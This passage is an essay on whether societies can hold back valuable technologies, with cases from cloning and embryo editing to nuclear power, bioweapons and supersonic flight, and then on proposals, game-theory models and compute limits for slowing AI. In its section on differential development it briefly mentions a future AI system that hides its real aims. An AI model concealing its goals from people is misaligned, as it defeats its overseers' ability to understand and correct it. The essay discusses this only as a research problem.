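AI Impacts' main doubt is whether any individual actor had a strong incentive to proceed. A faster vaccine would have saved many lives, but Pfizer would not have earned much more by selling it two months earlier. A lack of incentive explains less of the restraint on geoengineering. Even at the lowest benefit and the highest cost, any country that received more than 1% of the benefit would have a net gain. But that benefit is estimated for mid-century, so governments have not yet had to turn down most of it.

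The following cases are more varied, and a substitute was available in every one.

| Technology | Who held back | How long | What it cost them | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned babies | Every country, as far as anyone knows | Since the late 1990s | Some infertile people have no genetic child | Donor eggs and sperm, adoption |
| Gene-edited babies | Nearly all scientists | Since about 2015 | A few couples can't have a healthy genetic child | Testing embryos |
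| Nuclear power | Italy, Germany and others | Italy since 1987, Germany since 2023 | Up to tens of billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year in some countries | Coal, gas, and later wind and solar |
| Biological weapons | The United States and most other states | Since 1969 | Very little | Nuclear weapons for some, conventional weapons for the rest |
| Supersonic flight over land | The United States | 1973 to 2025 | A few hours on each long flight | Ordinary jets |
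| Mirror bacteria | The biologists closest to making them | Since 2024 | Possibly cheaper drugs | Chemical synthesis |

### Cloned and edited babies

After scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, governments tried for years to agree on a treaty against cloning people. *The global governance of human cloning* (Langlois, 2017) describes how the talks broke down because states disagreed about whether to ban cloning embryos for medical research. In 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration instead. UN News' *General Assembly approves declaration banning all forms of cloning* (2005) gives the vote as 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions and 36 absent, so fewer than half the members supported it. UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, debated a binding ban from 2008 to 2011 and dropped it.

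In 2007 legal experts at the United Nations University called reproductive cloning inevitable. At the time, about 50 countries had outlawed it and 140 had not, according to BioEdge's *UN group calls for ban on cloned babies*. Nearly twenty years later, nobody is known to have cloned a person, even in the countries that had no law against it.

The slow payoff of cloning, which Barnett and colleagues point to, helps explain this, as do safety concerns. When Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, they transferred 79 embryos to get two healthy babies. A technology that fails so often and has so few customers is easy to decline.

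Edited embryos are more tempting, because many parents would pay to spare their children a disease. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of two girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, and a court later revealed a third child. He spent three years in prison. Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses* describes an informal moratorium among scientists that is now under strain. In 2026 a team at Columbia University reported using a more precise method to edit human embryos that were not meant for pregnancy. Most of the embryos ended up with different genes in different cells, so an edit might miss the organ it was supposed to protect. One outside biologist thought the team might have broken a "gentleman's agreement".

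Entrepreneurs have also entered the field. Cathy Tie told NPR (2025) about her plans for a company that would edit embryos "with transparency and with good intentions". Center for Genetics and Society's *Q&A* says the aim was a trillion-dollar business, and reports that she closed that company and started another. The new company, Origin Genomics, hopes to show that the benefits of editing embryos outweigh the risks, according to *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026). *‘There is no way to stop this’* (Kleeman, 2026) takes its title from Tie's words.

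Three organizations that represent gene and cell therapy disagree with her. They called for a worldwide 10-year pause in 2025 (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*) and repeated the call that November in response to the new companies. Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, add that there is little medical need for editing. A couple who both carry cystic fibrosis can already have their embryos tested and choose one without the disease, since on average three in four will be free of it. Editing would help only the very rare couples whose embryos would all inherit a disorder.

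The legal barriers are weaker than the professional ones. As of November 2026, no country's law explicitly permitted heritable genome editing, according to Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026). But according to the University of Illinois News Bureau, the main American barrier is a clause in the federal budget that Congress has to renew every year. Restraint has held for about a decade, with one known breach. Its hardest test will come if editing becomes reliable and one country's clinics start to offer something that embryo testing can't, such as protection against heart disease.

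### Reactors that stayed expensive

Nuclear power is a clear example, because reactors worked and some countries gave them up anyway. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and Italy closed its reactors. Germany shut its last three in 2023. France, which has similar technology and wealth, gets most of its electricity from reactors and sells some of it to Italy.

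Nuclear power became harder to build after societies restricted it, although Bostrom expects forbidden technologies to become easier to build over time. AI Impacts reports that reactors at first followed the usual experience curve, getting cheaper as more were built. From about 1970, rules and protests reduced the number of new plants, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply and safely. High costs then gave governments another reason not to build. A refusal can therefore sustain itself when a technology improves mainly through use.

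A decision to give up a technology can also be reversed. Italy's government approved a draft law in 2025 to allow reactors again, and in 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy twenty years of electricity from a closed reactor at Three Mile Island to supply its data centres. These decisions fit the argument about substitutes fairly well. Countries gave up reactors while gas and coal were cheap and acceptable, and became interested again when they wanted more electricity without the emissions or the dependence on Russian gas.

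### A treaty that one side broke

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and a treaty banning such weapons followed in 1972. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its programme in secret, behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed the deaths on bad meat. The truth came out mainly through defectors, and President Yeltsin admitted it in 1992.

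AI Impacts cites this programme as the best example of a government secretly doing what nearly everyone condemns. The treaty had no inspectors and still has none, and laboratories that make weapons look much like those that make vaccines. The US State Department has judged in recent years that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes.

But "adopt or lose" also predicts that the side that gives up a useful weapon will suffer for it. The United States went without biological weapons for two decades while the Soviet Union stockpiled them, and the Soviet Union was the one that collapsed. American planners could do without them because they had nuclear weapons, which are more predictable and don't infect the country that uses them. The Soviet programme is therefore strong evidence that states will cheat on an agreement nobody can check, but it gives only weak support to the claim that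 those who keep the agreement must lose.

### A ban that ended and one that came early

In 1964 the US government flew supersonic aircraft over Oklahoma City for six months, producing up to eight sonic booms a day. About a quarter of the residents said they could never learn to live with the noise. In 1973 the government banned civil supersonic flight over land. That left Concorde with ocean routes, and airlines never flew more than 14 of the planes.

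The US ban on supersonic passenger flights over land probably wasn't the decisive reason supersonic airliners failed. The Soviet Union let its own, the Tu-144, fly over land, but the plane carried passengers for only about seven months and 55 flights. Both the Tu-144 and Concorde burned enormous amounts of fuel. The ban did, however, close the best US routes to anyone who might have built a better supersonic airliner.

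In June 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to repeal the 52-year-old ban on civil supersonic flight over land. By then Boom Supersonic had flown a test aircraft faster than sound at a height and speed where the boom bends upward before it reaches the ground, and NASA was building an aircraft designed to produce a soft thump instead. No supersonic airliner is in service yet. The government kept the ban for decades and moved to end it when the harm became avoidable, which supports neither the view that people can't decline a technology nor the view that they decline it for good.

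Biologists have declined to pursue mirror bacteria, which no one can yet make. Most molecules of life come in one of two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, and all known organisms use the same form of each main type. A bacterium built entirely from the opposite forms might escape immune systems and the viruses that normally kill bacteria. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had been working toward such an organism, warned in the journal *Science* that it could spread through people, animals and plants, and asked researchers not to create one.

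They thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away, so this case doesn't yet pass the test. The sacrifice is also small, because chemists can make mirror-image molecules for drugs without a living cell. Early restraint can be easy when, as here, nobody has built a company or a career on the technology and few laboratories could try to make it.

### Where restraint failed

Barnett and colleagues respond to such cases by citing nuclear weapons, which have no substitute of comparable power. The United States tested one in July 1945 and the Soviet Union in 1949. Nine countries have them now, despite a treaty in force since 1970 that was meant to stop their spread.

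Nuclear weapons are the determinists' best case, though a mixed one. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan all began work on one and stopped, and South Africa built six and dismantled them. Many of the countries that could build a bomb but haven't are American allies, who rely on American weapons as a substitute. Every great power has either its own nuclear weapons or a protector that has them. Competition seems to guarantee that some country will build an overwhelming weapon, but not that every country able to build one will.

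Britain's controls on machinery and America's controls on encryption failed in a different way. Besides banning machinery exports, Britain forbade skilled workers to emigrate. But in 1789 Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill and memorized the machine designs, sailed to America disguised as a farm worker. Within a few years he had a mill running in Rhode Island. In the 1990s the US government classed strong encryption as a munition and promoted the Clipper Chip, which would have given officials a way to read people's messages. Supporters of the encryption program PGP printed its code as a book, which they could legally export, and scanned it back into computers in Europe.

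Both governments were using the technology themselves, so everyone else had a reason to get it and none to join in the restraint. It was also easy to smuggle, because one person's memory or one book could hold enough to copy it. A reactor or a chip factory is far harder to smuggle because it needs thousands of specialised parts.

These cases refute the claim that people can't decline valuable technologies, but not the narrower claim that they can't decline ones that offer quick and overwhelming advantages. Only nuclear weapons clearly offered such advantages, and one technology is too little evidence to treat the narrower claim as a law of history.

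### Changing the order

Differential technological development is a middle course between banning a technology and letting it develop unchecked. A society that can't stop a technology may still be able to have the remedy ready first. In Dafoe's example, seatbelts could have been ready when cars arrived. In the 80,000 Hours interview he also mentions countermeasures, such as a vaccine made before a disease spreads, and substitutes, such as solar power that becomes cheap before people commit to coal.

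Having a substitute matters most in helping a society decline a technology. Embryo testing makes it easier to do without gene-edited babies, and cheap gas made it easier to do without nuclear reactors. Drago wants to apply the same method to AI by building systems that help workers, which would reduce demand for systems that replace them. People who want the world to refuse a technology may therefore achieve more by improving the alternative than by arguing for a ban.

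Dafoe considers the idea very important, though he doubts that anyone can find two viable paths and foresee where each leads. Foresight is especially hard because each path leads to further technologies with effects of their own. For example, someone who promoted diesel cars to reduce carbon emissions might not have foreseen how much they would pollute city air.

Another problem with the seatbelt example is that inventing the belt earlier wouldn't have made people willing to fit and wear it, and that willingness was what was missing for most of the time before seatbelts became mandatory. In 1885, a year before Karl Benz patented his car, the American Edward Claghorn patented a belt for securing a person to a fixed object, but the United States didn't require seatbelts in new cars until 1968.

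Some safety work would also happen without special effort, because customers want products that behave well. Dafoe's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers worried about advanced AI helped to develop it, and he suggests that without them the market might have produced it about two years later. He still thinks such work is a good bet. He advises looking for problems that companies have no reason to solve in time, such as a future system that hides its real aims, while today's products work well enough to sell.

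### The proposals to slow AI

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be built safely and the public strongly supports building it. The signatories ranged from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. Like the proposal on mirror bacteria, the statement concerned something nobody had yet built, but some of the world's richest companies were already trying to build superintelligence.

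During 2026, leaders of those companies publicly supported slowing down as well. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that competitors could discuss safety. He asked because the law treats an agreement between rivals to hold back their products much as it treats price-fixing. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

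On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports their claim that statements by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement to slow AI. Rivals may lawfully express the same opinion in public, so the subscribers will need to show an actual agreement. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

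The lawsuit is relevant to Kurzweil's claim that stopping progress would mean repealing capitalism. AI companies compete partly because the law forbids them to cooperate. Governments wrote that law for good reasons, but they could make an exception to it without repealing anything else.

Altman went further in December, saying that governments will have to limit how intelligent AI may become relative to people, so that people can still understand and control it (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*). He was not very confident that AI could be left to improve itself without something going wrong, and wanted limits on "how fast and how far that is allowed to go". He didn't expect the limits to last forever, because he thinks people will get smarter too.

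Such remarks are easy to make when nothing binds the speaker to them, and OpenAI still plans to have an automated researcher by March 2028. But they may still be sincere, because a company that would lose by slowing down alone can want a rule that slows everyone.

### Arms race or suicide race

Grace uses a simple game to show when that is true. Two players each decide whether to build a powerful AI. A player who builds loses 1 unit, and a player who builds alone also takes 10 units from the other. If anyone builds, there is some chance of a disaster in which each player loses 10 units and nobody wins anything. If neither builds, both get zero.

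| Chance of disaster | You build alone | Both build | Only your rival builds | Your best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +9 | −1 | −10 | Always build |
| 50% | −1 | −6 | −10 | Do what your rival does |
| 100% | −11 | −11 | −10 | Never build |

The top row is an ordinary arms race, and Grace calls the bottom one a suicide race. With these payoffs, building alone stops being worthwhile when the chance of disaster exceeds 45%, but building in response to a rival remains worthwhile until that chance reaches 90%.

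The numbers are made up, as Grace emphasises, and human extinction would be far worse than losing 10 units. If a disaster costs 100 units instead, building alone stops paying at a risk of about 8%. In the survey Grace cites, the median machine-learning researcher put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at 5–10%. But the other threshold stays at 90%, because a rival who builds has already exposed everyone to the disaster. Higher stakes therefore make it much easier to keep an agreement not to build, and do almost nothing to persuade a player who thinks the other side is building already. (The model assumes that a second project adds no risk of its own. If racing makes both sides careless, that threshold falls too.)

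A lot depends on whether each side can see what the other is doing, and the Soviet biological weapons programme shows what can happen when they can't.

### Could a slowdown hold?

One reason rivalry might defeat these efforts is that AI companies, unlike the makers of a Covid vaccine, expect to capture much of the value themselves. Barnett and colleagues also argue that a country which refuses AI will quickly fall far behind the rest. AI Impacts adds that it is hard to tell a data centre that is training an AI from one that is updating a search engine, and that norms formed in a small, young field may not work in one where many people have already built careers. Restraint must also be more complete for AI than for nuclear power, because halving the number of reactors roughly halves the waste, while a single dangerous AI system might be enough to cause a global disaster.

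Better algorithms would also weaken any fixed limit on computing power. If algorithms keep becoming 3.5 times as efficient each year, as Whitfill and colleagues estimate, then after three years a developer could match a forbidden model with about one forty-third of the computing power. Progress would probably be slower under a limit, since researchers need computing power for their experiments, but the limit would still have to fall over time. A trained model is also a file that a thief can copy, so it is more like encryption software than a reactor.

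A slowdown is arguably feasible because few organisations would have to take part. A handful of companies train the most capable models, and nearly all of them depend on chips from TSMC and machines from ASML. The largest data centres use as much electricity as a city, so they are hard to hide. Inspectors who knew where the chips were could check compliance with an agreement, which nobody could do with Biopreparat, the Soviet bioweapons programme.

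Grace also rejects the assumption that China would race ahead if the United States slowed down. The Chinese government has as much reason as the American one to fear losing power to machines. Countries with very different cultures have become similarly cautious about cloning and embryo editing, mostly without a treaty. That parallel is weaker than it looks, because neither technology threatened to shift the balance of power. Her point that China could propose a mutual slowdown is stronger, since Americans often discuss Chinese policy as if it were fixed.

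A delay seems more feasible than a permanent ban. Governments can control chips now because they are scarce, but chips won't necessarily stay scarce, and each year of better algorithms makes smaller stocks more dangerous.

Suppose the United States and China agreed on a limit for AI, with chip inspections, and both stayed below it for five years although their companies could have profitably exceeded it. That would be strong evidence against Barnett and colleagues, because the two countries would have held back a technology with large, quick advantages and no good substitute. Their view would gain support if a government secretly broke such an agreement and gained a decisive lead, or if developers outside it matched the forbidden models with chips the inspectors had never counted. A failure to reach any agreement would be weaker evidence, since it could mean either that rivalry is too strong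 or that most governments don't believe the danger is real.
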